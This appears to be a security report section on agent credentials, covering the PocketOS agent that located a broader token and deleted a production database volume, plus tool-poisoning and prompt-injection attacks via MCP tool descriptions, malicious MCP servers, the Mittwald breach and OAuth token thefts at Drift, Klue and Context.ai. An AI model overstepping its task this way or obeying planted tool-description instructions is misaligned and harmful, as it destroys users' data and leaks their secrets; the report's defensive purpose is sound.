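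Crane wrote the post the day after the deletion, before the database was recovered. The newest backup PocketOS could find then was three months old. Rental companies had customers arriving that Saturday morning and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild them from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says Railway later recovered the database with all its data. The request had also made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery.

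The two accounts also disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway's tokens have no limits by operation, environment or resource, so each one gives full control. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access. An account token reaches everything in the account, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project and can be limited to one of its environments. The fourth, OAuth, lets outside applications act for a user with permissions the user has approved. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Railway concedes that its steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required.

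Railway's answer addresses only half of Crane's complaint. Workspace and project tokens limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab describes only OAuth as limiting what it can do. A project token confined to staging should have stopped the agent from deleting the production volume. However, PocketOS wanted the token to manage its services' domains, presumably including those of the live service. A project token for the production environment would have covered that job but, going by Railway's description, could also have deleted the same volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

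Giving the agent a narrower token for its staging work would not have been enough, because the agent went looking for another one. The domain token also had to be narrower or inaccessible to the agent. If the agent's job had been to delete unused volumes, it would have needed permission to delete them, and it could have deleted the wrong one even with an appropriate credential.

For that kind of mistake, the ability to undo matters more than the credential. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through its API would remain recoverable for 48 hours. The dashboard already worked this way, and the difference had surprised other customers. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent,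 as the documentation says.

The change didn't alter the token's authority, so its exposure score would be the same as before, but a deletion would now probably do far less damage. The delay only helps if someone notices the deletion within two days. It also covers only the volume, so an agent that signed in to the database and erased its records would not trigger the delay.

Railway also recommends its remote MCP server, where the user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. This leaves no token on disk. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent cannot go rogue there because the server offers a fixed set of tools is too strong. A fixed tool can still make the wrong change to a project the user selected, and the PocketOS agent could have bypassed the server anyway by using the token it found.

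### Theft

Once a credential has leaked, a thief can use it without the agent. On 5 November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) disclosed that attackers were using AI agents to search GitHub for applications' secrets and then to act inside the organisations that owned them. In one case, the attacker's agent found a secret in a public repository, signed in as the application it belonged to, and began taking data from Azure Key Vault, where Microsoft's cloud customers store passwords and keys. This took five minutes from the start of the search, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian.

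The credential belonged to an application, but a thief could use a person's leaked token in much the same way. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. In a different campaign, which began with guessed passwords, attackers gained privileged access in less than three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). ARTEX, an open-source program published for security testing, uses AI agents to plan and carry out an attack. The GitGuardian article says the attacker in the five-minute case used ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft's later report attributes the case only to agentic software in general.

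GitGuardian also tested how well an agent built on ARTEX could find secrets in a simulated repository. In every run where it investigated, the agent found eight of the nine planted credentials, including one that the developer had supposedly removed in the next version. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test measured discovery but not theft. GitGuardian sells secret detection and so has a commercial interest in this result, but the result is consistent with the Microsoft case.

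Credentials that people lend to agents can end up in public repositories. Cybernews reports that Apiiro found real secrets from Claude Code's settings files in 1,105 repositories, and that in 539 of them Claude had co-written the change to the file. This doesn't fit well with Cherny's explanation that people must have uploaded the files by hand.

A narrower credential limits what a thief can reach. According to Infobae, the thief's reach depends on the permissions granted to the application, so a secret without access to the vault would not have let the thief open it. An expiry date helps against old leaks, because a token that expired last month won't work for someone who finds it today in an old version of a file.

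Neither limit helps much if the thief is quick and the credential is meant to give access to something valuable. If an application needs access to the vault, a thief who signs in as the application gets that access too. Even a one-hour credential would have lasted twelve times as long as this intrusion took. The thief may also take longer-lived secrets from the vault, which keep working after the first credential expires. The same applies if thieves take tokens from a software vendor that stores them for many customers.

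The owner therefore has to cancel the leaked credential and replace any other secrets it gave access to. Help Net Security also advises checking the logs for keys, accounts and permissions created with the credential while it was exposed, because the thief could use them to get back in.

### Who acted?

Those logs may not show who did what. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API handled the PocketOS agent's request as it would a command from a developer or an automated build. The token was valid and the account had permission. A log based on the token alone would show that PocketOS's account deleted a volume at a certain time, just as it would if an employee had done it deliberately.

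Suppose GitHub's log shows that Dana's account copied a private file into a public repository. Dana may have copied it, or the agent may have done so at Dana's request, by mistake, or because it followed an instruction in a stranger's issue. A thief may also have copied the token and used it. In each case, the log would name Dana's account because the credential authenticates Dana. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, the pull request that revealed the user's salary would also have appeared under the user's name.

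The right response depends on which of these happened. After a theft, Dana must replace the token at once and look for other access the thief has created. After an injection, Dana needs to find the planted text and check what else the agent did after reading it. A new token with the same permissions would leave the agent just as exposed. If the company can't tell which happened, it may have to do all of this, and Dana may get the blame for something the agent did. A dishonest employee could just as easily blame the agent for something they did themselves.

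Other details in the log help only a little. Dana and an agent on Dana's laptop normally share a network address. A request may include the name of the program that sent it, but the sender can change that name, and Help Net Security quotes Microsoft as saying that attackers who use ARTEX do. Microsoft thinks behaviour is harder to disguise, since ARTEX sends bursts of varied requests and retries quickly. This pattern may help tell a machine from a person, but it is less useful for telling a thief's agent from Dana's own, which may also work in bursts and retry when something fails.

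The agent's transcript is better evidence. Crane could tell that the agent was responsible because PocketOS had a record of the command it ran. If Dana's company keeps transcripts, it can compare them with GitHub's log. Any request that appears only in the log came from Dana, a thief or a program that the transcripts don't cover. But an agent with access to the disk on Dana's laptop might change or delete a transcript stored there, so the company should keep a copy elsewhere.

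A fine-grained token that belongs to Dana still identifies Dana, so narrowing its permissions doesn't show whether she or the agent made a request. A separate token for the agent helps somewhat if the service records which token made each request, although a thief who copied it would then look like the agent. A fuller record would identify the agent, the person it was working for and the task. Even that would not show whether the agent was following Dana's instruction or a stranger's, because both lead to the same authenticated request. To find that out, an investigator has to see what the agent read before it acted.

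## Connecting an agent to an MCP server

An MCP server is one more party that can misuse a credential. It supplies text that the model reads, and it often holds a token. A user should examine a new server and restrict what it can reach before giving it any access. A remote server also needs authorization, and the MCP specification has detailed rules for this.

### Vetting a server

The model learns what a server's tools do from descriptions that the server's author writes. A hostile author can hide instructions in these descriptions, an attack researchers call tool poisoning. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool named `get_company_data` whose altered description leads the agent to read confidential information. The agent doesn't have to call the tool for the attack to work, because the description is already in the context.

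A description can also change how the agent uses a different server. Bühler and colleagues tested a server that tells the time. Its description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a particular address whenever the model used a separate wallet tool. The time server had no access to the wallet, but the agent did, so the agent became a confused deputy. The NSA also warns that many clients can't distinguish between tools with the same name, so a hostile server may receive calls meant for a trusted one. A user therefore has to consider all the connected servers together.

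Some servers are harmless when the user approves them but change later. The NSA describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation, then replaced it after its second use with one that got the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. According to the NSA, an approved server can often gain new abilities without another approval.

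The same thing has happened outside the laboratory. A package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email, began copying users' messages to its developer in version 1.0.16. The developer deleted the package from the public registry after researchers asked about it, but BeyondMachines points out that this did not remove it from machines that already had it.

For a local server, the user can install one fixed version, read its code and repeat the review before each update. The NSA recommends choosing actively maintained projects, because many popular servers have been abandoned. Reading only the tool descriptions is not enough. One malicious Google Maps server had innocent descriptions, but its code assembled a different web address from a list of character codes and sent requests there. With a remote server, the user can't see the code or stop the operator from changing it. A client could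 save the descriptions and ask the user again if they change, but this would not reveal a change in the code.

A listing in a registry is weak evidence that a server is safe. The security company OX Security got a malicious test server into nine of the eleven registries it tried, according to its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*.

A server that isn't malicious can still leak its token. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Contentful/Mcp-Tools package* (2026) describes a flaw in the server for Contentful, a system for managing website content. Two of the server's tools let the model set the host for a request, and the server attached its personal access token to every request. An attacker who could influence the call could direct it to their own host and collect the token, even though the token never passed through the model. Users reviewing a server that holds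 a credential should look for any tool that lets the model set where a request goes.

### Isolating a local server

A review will miss some hostile code, so the user should also limit what a local server can do. Most local servers run with all the user's permissions. AgentBound, which Bühler and colleagues first released in October 2025, gives each server a short list of permissions and uses the operating system to enforce it.

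The list, called a manifest, names general abilities such as reading files, reading environment variables or connecting to the internet. When the agent starts the server, the user chooses which folder, variable or web address each ability covers. A program called AgentBox then runs the server in a container that provides only those things. The server's code doesn't have to change. In the running example, a local GitHub server would get a connection to GitHub and the variable that holds its own token. It could not read Dana's database password or the keys that other servers keep in `.claude.json`.

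Bühler and colleagues first tried AgentBox on a server they had written to steal a private SSH key. Without AgentBox, the server read the key and sent it out. When they blocked only the network, the server could read the key but not send it. With full restrictions, it could not read the key. They then tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBox stopped eight and failed to stop five. The remaining server combined several attacks, and AgentBox stopped some of them.

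The time server's attack on the wallet was among the failures, because the transfer went through a connection that the user had allowed. Similarly, a GitHub server with a classic token could still publish a private file through GitHub, the one address it must be able to reach. The container restricts where the token can go but not what it can do there, so the server still needs a narrow token. AgentBox also downloads and installs the server's package before it restricts the network, so code that runs during installation might be able to contact an attacker.

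Bühler and colleagues used language models to write the manifests for 296 popular servers. About 80% of these servers needed to read environment variables, where local servers usually get their credentials. The team sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers and reports an accuracy of 80.9%, but this is based on only 21 verdicts, 17 of them favourable. Another four developers were still discussing theirs, and 71 never replied.

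Comparing the generated manifests with hand-written ones for 48 servers gives better evidence. They agreed on 787 of 816 decisions (about 96%), although many of the decisions were easy because few servers need a camera or a microphone. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest left out a permission that the human had included. Such an under-grant may stop the server from working, but it doesn't expose anything. AgentBox added about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's start and less than a thousandth of a second to each operation, so speed is no reason to avoid it.

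### The dispute over local servers

To start a local server, the client runs a command from its configuration. In April 2026, OX Security reported that the official MCP software kits run whatever command they find there, even if it doesn't start an MCP server. Its researchers noticed this in GPT Researcher, which let users set up their own MCP servers. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* explains that the researchers entered an ordinary system command in place of a server. The program ran the command, then returned an error because no server had started.

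Anyone who can change the configuration can therefore run commands on the machine and read the application's keys. OX Security found several ways to do this, including web forms open to strangers and prompt injection in code editors, and ran commands on six live services. Only three of the ten affected products it listed had a patch at the time. The company estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable and cites 150 million downloads, but the download count is weak evidence of how many installations an attacker could reach.

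OX asked Anthropic to change the software kits, but Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour expected. ITPro quotes a statement in which Anthropic argues that the attack requires the user to approve a change to a file. This is a reasonable answer for a code editor that asks before changing its configuration, but not for a web service that accepts a configuration from a stranger. OX also says its attack on the editor Windsurf needed no action from the user. According to OX, Anthropic holds developers responsible for checking what they pass to the software kit. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers.

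Anthropic is right that a function for starting programs must be able to start them. But thousands of developers use these kits, and some of them will connect that function to a web form. OX proposes that the kits run only commands from an approved list. That would stop the simplest attacks, but OX got around such a list in Upsonic, one of the ten products, through the arguments to `npx`, a common tool that can download and run other programs.

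A user like Dana should treat the MCP configuration as code. Only she should be able to change it, so the agent should not have write access to the file. A company that offers MCP connections to its customers should let them choose from servers it has already set up rather than enter commands.

### Authorizing a remote server

A remote server runs on another company's machines, so the user can't put it in a container. The main limit on it is the token that the user's client sends. The steps below follow the Model Context Protocol's draft authorization page, published in October 2026, after the July release. They use OAuth and apply only to connections over the web.

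Suppose Dana's company records bugs in an online service called Tracker, and Dana wants an agent to summarize them. Tracker and the messages below are invented, with some fields left out and long values cut short. The client first sends a request without a token, and Tracker's MCP server refuses it:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="issues:read",
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.tracker.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
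```

The refusal contains the scope that the request needs and the address of a short description of the server. The client fetches the description:

```
{
  "resource": "https://mcp.tracker.example",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.tracker.example"],
  "scopes_supported": ["issues:read"]
}
```

This identifies the authorization server that issues tokens for Tracker. The client looks up that server's details and saves its official name, the issuer, for a later check. The client also needs an ID for the application that the authorization server will recognize.

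The client should request only the scopes listed in the server's refusal. If the refusal lists none, the client should request everything under `scopes_supported`. That field should contain only the minimum scopes, but if a server's author puts every scope there, clients will request them all.

The client then opens Dana's browser at the authorization server:

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
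  &client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fagent.example%2Fclient.json
  &redirect_uri=http%3A%2F%2Flocalhost%3A8765%2Fcallback
  &scope=issues%3Aread
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.tracker.example
  &state=p83k
  &code_challenge=Zk3v...&code_challenge_method=S256
Host: login.tracker.example
```

The `resource` parameter identifies the one MCP server that the token is for. Clients must always send it, even to an authorization server that doesn't support it. The `code_challenge` is a scrambled form of a secret that the client has just created. The client reveals the secret only when it collects the token, so someone who intercepts the sign-in code can't use it. *Authorization Security Considerations*, part of the Model Context Protocol's July release, requires a client to stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for this method, called PKCE.

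Dana signs in and sees a page asking whether the application may read issues. She should check the application's name and the address that will receive the answer. Here the address is `localhost`, meaning her own computer, and another program on it could pretend to be the agent's application. If she approves, the browser returns to the client with a code:

```
http://localhost:8765/callback?code=Q7f2&state=p83k
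  &iss=https%3A%2F%2Flogin.tracker.example
```

The client compares `iss` with the issuer it saved, and the two must match exactly. This prevents a mix-up attack. For example, Dana might also connect to a weather server whose authorization server belongs to an attacker. When she starts to sign in there, the attacker redirects her browser to Tracker's sign-in page. Tracker issues a code, but the client treats it as the weather service's and sends it to the attacker. PKCE may not help, because the client sends the PKCE secret along with the code. With the issuer check, the client finds Tracker's issuer in `iss` instead of the weather service's and stops before sending the code.

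Accounts of the July release differ on whether this check is mandatory. The announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) says clients must validate the issuer, while *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) says they must do so when it is present. The October draft explains the difference. Authorization servers should include the issuer but don't have to. The client must check the issuer if it is included, but must reject a response without one only when the server has advertised that it always includes it. If the server neither includes the issuer nor advertises that it does, the client doesn't have this protection.

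The client can now exchange the code for a token:

```
POST /token
Host: login.tracker.example

grant_type=authorization_code&code=Q7f2&code_verifier=m9Xc...
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.tracker.example
```

Some authorization servers issue tokens that a service can read directly. Once decoded, Dana's might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.tracker.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "https://mcp.tracker.example",
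  "scope": "issues:read",
  "exp": 1796475600
}
```

The `aud` field is the audience, the server the token is meant for, and `exp` is the expiry time, in this case 13:00 UTC on 5 December 2026. Tracker's MCP server must reject any token that isn't meant for it. If Dana sends the weather server a token issued for that server, the token won't work at Tracker. But if the weather server obtained a token for Tracker, it could use it there, because the audience doesn't show who is presenting the token.

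### Asking for more scope

Dana now asks the agent to close a bug that someone has fixed. Her token permits only reading, so the server refuses:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="issues:write",
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.tracker.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The client asks the authorization server for `issues:read issues:write`, and Dana may see another consent page. If she approves, the client gets a new token and retries the request. It should give up after a few failures. When the MCP server refuses a request, it should list every scope the operation needs, so that Dana doesn't have to approve them one at a time.

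The client requests the old scope as well as the new one because the Model Context Protocol recommends keeping the permissions a client already has. This is convenient, but the token keeps gaining permissions without losing any. After the agent has closed the bug, it can still write to Tracker, and it may keep that ability each time the client renews the token. A more careful client would get a separate token for the change and discard it afterwards, which the specification doesn't forbid.

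The scope may also be broader than the request, because `issues:write` lets the agent change every issue that Dana can change unless Tracker defines narrower scopes. An instruction planted in a bug report could lead the agent to attempt a change that Dana never requested. The refusal would then produce a consent page that looks normal, but Dana should be suspicious of a request for write access if she had only asked for a summary.

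### Why a server must not pass a token on

Some bug reports in Tracker link to files in a separate document store. To read a linked file, Tracker's MCP server could forward Dana's token to the store. The July rules in Model Context Protocol forbid this practice, called token passthrough.

If the document store checks the token's audience, it will refuse the token, because the token is for Tracker. Forwarding works only if the store accepts tokens meant for other services. In that case, any MCP server that Dana sends a token to might be able to open her documents with it, although she agreed only to let an agent read bug reports. The store's log also might not show that Tracker's server was involved.

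The server must instead get a second token from the document store's own authorization server. It can do this through token exchange, a standard method for trading one token for another. The second token has the document store as its audience, and the store can decide separately what Tracker's server may do.

An MCP server that connects to another service can also let an attacker bypass the user's consent. The server may use one client ID with that service for all its users, and once Dana has approved that ID, the service may stop showing her the consent page. An attacker can then register an application with the MCP server and send Dana a link that starts a new sign-in. If she opens it, the service skips the consent page because she has already approved the ID, and the authorization code goes to the attacker. To prevent this, the July rules require the MCP server to get the user's consent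 for each newly registered application before forwarding the user to the other service.

### How the rules have changed

The first version of MCP had no authorization rules at all. Later revisions added them in stages:

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; authors of servers chose their own methods |
| March 2025 | An optional OAuth flow for servers on the web |
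| June 2025 | A separate role for the authorization server; the `resource` parameter |
| November 2025 | Requests for more scope; a new way for clients to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | The issuer check; client credentials tied to one authorization server; clearer rules on renewing tokens and adding scopes |

Tabata points out that OAuth systems have used all of these methods for years and that the July revision mostly clarifies how to apply them to MCP. A server that follows an older revision may lack some of them, so a user should check which revision a server supports.

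### What the protocol leaves open

Authorization is still optional in the MCP specification, so a server can comply with it and let anyone call its tools. Trend Micro's *Über das Netzwerk exponierte MCP-Server sind Backdoors* reports 492 MCP servers on the network with no client authentication or encryption, and the company's *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit* says the number of exposed servers almost tripled within months. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz set up decoy servers and recorded attacks on them, including credential theft. Trend Micro and Wiz both sell security products, but the NSA reports the same problem.

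The OAuth flow also doesn't help with most local servers, because they still take credentials from their environment, so Dana's local GitHub server can keep using a classic token with no expiry date.

In May 2026, the NSA criticised MCP for relying on bearer tokens without rules for renewing them, revoking them or preventing their reuse. It was referring to the November 2025 revision, but most of the problem remains in the July text. Authorization servers "should" issue short-lived access tokens, but there is no maximum lifetime. They must regularly replace the refresh tokens of applications that can't keep a secret, which include most desktop programs. But MCP's security rules don't cover how an MCP server should learn that a user has withdrawn a grant. If Dana withdrew hers at noon and the access token expired at 13:00, a server that checks only the expiry time would accept the token for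 another hour.

The NSA also says that clients and servers have no standard way to exchange information about roles and permissions when they connect. Many servers keep minimal logs or none, which makes it harder to find out who acted. The agency recommends logging each tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved.

The July release of the Model Context Protocol removed one of the NSA's concerns and may have created another. Earlier versions gave each connection a session ID, which an attacker could steal to impersonate the client. The new version has no session IDs. A server that needs to remember something between calls can give the model a reference, such as a `basket_id` for a shopping basket, to include in later calls. The server must still check that the caller may use that basket. Otherwise, an attacker could use prompt injection to get the reference from the model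 and then use the basket.

### Servers that confuse their callers

The same mistake can happen with a whole account. If a server signs in to Slack with an administrator's token and uses it for every request, every caller gets the administrator's access and Slack can't tell the callers apart, as with the shared service account described earlier.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, March 2026) calls this "caller identity confusion". The study covered 6,137 MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. A program traced the code from each incoming tool call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looked for a check on the caller along the way. When the code was unclear, the program ran the server and tried the call.

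The study flagged 2,846 servers, or 46.4%. Not all of these reuse one person's permission for another person. The study's results by category add up to 1,279 servers with no check, 242 that checked once and saved the result, and 1,639 with incomplete or inconsistent checks. Some servers fall into more than one group. The table containing these results seems to cover only about 5,400 servers, which would put the flagged share closer to 53%.

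The figure probably overstates how many servers a stranger could attack. The attack requires access to a server that a legitimate user has already authorized. Many MCP servers run locally, but Huang and colleagues tested them through a program that made them callable over a network. A server could therefore fail the test even if nobody else could normally reach it. Their program also missed 8% to 10% of the authorization checks in a sample of 100 projects, which could make some servers look less secure than they are.

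Even so, the problem affects well-known projects. Huang and colleagues found that eight of 87 MCP projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars had authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server. Two of the flaws already had public identifiers, and the developers of another project had fixed theirs. A similar failure occurred at Asana, which makes project management software. AuthZed reports that in June 2025 a bug in Asana's MCP server could have shown one customer's data to another.

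Huang and colleagues blame the servers' developers, not the MCP specification. The specification gives a remote server a way to identify the caller, through the token that each request carries. But checking that token isn't enough if the server then uses one shared credential for everybody. For each request, the server must also check what the caller is allowed to do, or use a credential that belongs to that caller. Someone setting up a shared server can test this with two accounts, by using the second to request something that only the first can open.

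### The Mittwald breach

Even a server that keeps its callers apart can expose them all if it has a flaw. Mittwald, a German company that hosts websites for web agencies, had an MCP server that let customers use AI assistants to manage their accounts in mStudio, its control panel. In autumn 2026, an attacker used that server to break into 56 customer projects.

*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the report that managing director Robert Meyer published on 7 November. The attacker first tested a flaw in the MCP server on 21 October. From 23 October, they behaved like an ordinary customer, registering test accounts and trying simple attacks. On 27 October, they opened another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November, locked the attacker's first account and switched off the MCP server. The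 next day it blocked the affected projects and disabled mStudio logins and SSH access.

The flaw exposed the session tokens of customers who had used the MCP server. The attacker did not get passwords, but a stolen session token lets a thief skip both the password and any second factor. Each token gave all the customer's rights in mStudio, including access to every project the customer could reach. Mittwald revoked all the tokens and also blocked customers' API keys as a precaution.

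Mittwald hasn't explained the flaw. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) notes that it could have been in the company's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries. Meyer believes the attacker used AI because only seconds passed between some steps, but an ordinary script could be just as fast, and Mittwald has offered no other evidence.

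KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) reports a second attack on the night before 12 November. Mittwald then disabled mStudio and SSH access again. The article advises anyone who had used the MCP server since 27 October to replace their keys, SSH access and other login details.

Customers could not have prevented this by vetting the server, because the company was real and the flaw was hidden. Shorter sessions would have helped only a little, because the attacker could read new tokens for eight days as customers used the server. Narrower tokens would have helped more. If each token had covered only the project the customer's assistant was working on, the attacker could not have used it to open the customer's other projects. If a service doesn't offer such tokens, a customer may be able to get a similar result by creating a second user with access to a single project and connecting the assistant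 as that user.

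## Connecting agents to third-party online services

The tokens stolen from Mittwald were for its own control panel. Many AI applications instead connect to accounts that their users have with other companies, such as Google, Microsoft or Salesforce, and the application's vendor keeps tokens for those accounts. A thief who breaks into the vendor can use these tokens to read its customers' mail or sales records without finding any flaw in the other companies' systems.

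### What "allow" leaves behind

Suppose Dana wants to try Minutes, a fictional AI assistant that reads her calendar and prepares notes for each meeting. Minutes sends her to Google, where she clicks "allow". Google records a grant that lists her account, the application and the scopes she approved. The vendor's server then gets an access token through an OAuth flow like the one for Tracker. It usually stores a refresh token too, because the assistant has to work when Dana isn't there to sign in.

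Microsoft accounts work in much the same way, but with different defaults for who may approve access. Google lets users approve access to their own mail, files and calendar unless an administrator has restricted this. Since 2025, Microsoft's default policy for work accounts has required an administrator's approval before an outside application can reach files, and Microsoft later extended this to mail and calendars. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores a company's contacts, sales and support cases. An application connected to Salesforce acts as the user who approved it. If that user can see every customer's record, so can the application.

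A refresh token issued to a web service usually works only with a secret that identifies the application. This stops someone who has only the token, but an attacker inside the vendor's systems may well find both.

The grant can outlive Dana's password. Trend Micro explains that an authorized application doesn't need the password, so its tokens survive a password change. The security company Material Security says the same in an article it contributed to The Hacker News. Google does, however, cancel a refresh token that covers Gmail when the user changes their password. Material Security adds that grants don't expire when employees leave, although a grant normally stops working once an administrator closes the user's account. A user who wants to cut off an application should still withdraw the grant itself.

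Few companies seem to track these grants. In Material Security's research, 45% of organisations did nothing to monitor them at scale, and another 33% relied on manual methods such as spreadsheets. Material Security sells a monitoring product, so it benefits from these figures.

### Three routes into Salesforce

From mid-2025 to mid-2026, attackers using methods associated with the extortion group ShinyHunters stole data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attackers abused trusted OAuth connections and did not need a vulnerability in Salesforce, according to Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) summarises the three routes that Microsoft identified in July 2026.

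On the first route, the attackers telephoned employees, pretended to be IT support and talked them through Salesforce's consent page. The employees approved an application that looked like Salesforce's own Data Loader but belonged to the attackers. Google lost business contact data, most of it public, to this campaign in June 2025. Another route needed no credential, because some companies had given anonymous visitors to their Salesforce sites too much access.

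In the remaining route, attackers stole tokens from a vendor whose application customers had already approved. This works without any employee making a mistake, and multifactor authentication doesn't stop it because nobody signs in. Microsoft lists three cases: Drift in August 2025, Gainsight in November 2025 and Klue in June 2026. The Gainsight attack affected more than 200 Salesforce accounts. People using the ShinyHunters name said the Drift and Gainsight attacks together reached almost 1,000 organisations, but nobody has confirmed this.

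Such a theft barely shows up in sign-in logs, because the requests come from an approved application. The useful evidence is which application made each request, what scopes it holds and how much data it reads. Microsoft worked with Salesforce to add this information to its own monitoring product, so its write-up also advertises that product. Only customers who also pay for Salesforce's event monitoring get the full version.

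### Drift and Klue

Drift was an AI chat agent for sales teams, and its owner, Salesloft, stored the OAuth tokens that connected it to customers' accounts. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the company traced the theft of these tokens to its GitHub account. An intruder used the account between March and June 2025 to download code and add a guest user, and later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Salesloft's explanation is more credible than Material Security's suggestion that the tokens probably came from phishing, because it is based on an investigation by the security firm Mandiant.

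The thieves used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the thieves exported customers' Salesforce records and searched them for passwords and cloud access keys. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

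At first, Salesloft thought that only customers who used Salesforce were affected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. These tokens worked only for accounts connected to Drift, so the thieves could not use them to read other mailboxes at the same companies.

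Google's figure of more than 700 organisations, reported in The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth breach via Drift AI* (2025), is an estimate of those "potentially impacted", not a count of confirmed thefts. IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) reports that attackers were still using data from the Drift theft in January 2026, when Grubhub, a food delivery company, faced extortion. Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni explains that revoking Drift's tokens did not cancel the other keys that thieves had found in the exported records. Each customer had to replace those keys itself.

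Klue supplies sales teams with information about their competitors. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), an attacker used a stolen GitHub personal access token on 11 June 2026 to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' accounts. The code collected access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. The security firm CrowdStrike could not determine how the attacker obtained the GitHub token.

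Help Net Security's *LastPass customer data exposed through Klue supply chain attack* (2026) reports that Klue had earlier traced the breach to a credential created for a limited pilot in 2022. ISMS.online's *Klueless* (2026) identifies this credential as the GitHub token. Klue had given this static credential to another company for the pilot. Nobody revoked it afterwards, and it later gave access to many customers' tokens.

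Klue says it disabled the GitHub token and replaced its OAuth credentials on the morning of 12 June, after a warning from Salesforce. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) dates the first suspicious activity to 12:56 UTC on 11 June. According to Datadog's timeline, Klue cut off access to Salesforce on 12 June but did not revoke all customers' OAuth credentials until 13 June. Klue's summary may refer only to the first credentials it replaced.

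Even on Klue's faster timeline, the attacker had time to copy a lot of data. LastPass, which makes a password manager, lost customers' contact details, sales records and information from support cases, but not their stored passwords. *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, reports that more than a dozen organisations had confirmed they were affected. According to NHIMG, a second criminal group that was demanding payment claimed that 195 customers were affected.

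Klue has since banned personal access tokens from its GitHub organisation, including fine-grained ones. It now uses GitHub Apps and credentials that expire automatically. These changes address how Klue was breached, but it still needs tokens for its customers' accounts to offer the same integrations.

### One employee's "Allow All"

Vercel hosts websites and web applications, and its customers store their applications' settings there, including passwords and keys. The attack on Vercel began at another company, Context.ai, which released an AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents could make documents and presentations and act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google settings appear to have allowed this.

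In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud environment and shut the product down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Trend Micro later dated the start of the attack to about February, when malware on a Context.ai employee's machine stole credentials.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables. Neither company explains how a token for an application led to control of the whole Google account.

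Vercel calls these variables "non-sensitive" because customers had not switched on the setting that prevents anyone from reading the values later. They could still contain database passwords or keys, and Vercel told customers to replace them. It also warned that deleting a project would not cancel the keys stored in it. Vercel found only a small number of affected customers, although one broad grant had put all of them at some risk.

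Context.ai points out that Vercel was not its customer. A check of Vercel's suppliers would therefore probably have missed the connection, but the list of applications that employees had authorized in Google Workspace would have shown it.

### Composio's connections

Composio is the most relevant to agents because its business is connecting them to other services. Users of a developer's agent connect their accounts through Composio, which stores the credentials and uses them when the agent calls a tool. On 21 May 2026, an attacker stole some of those credentials.

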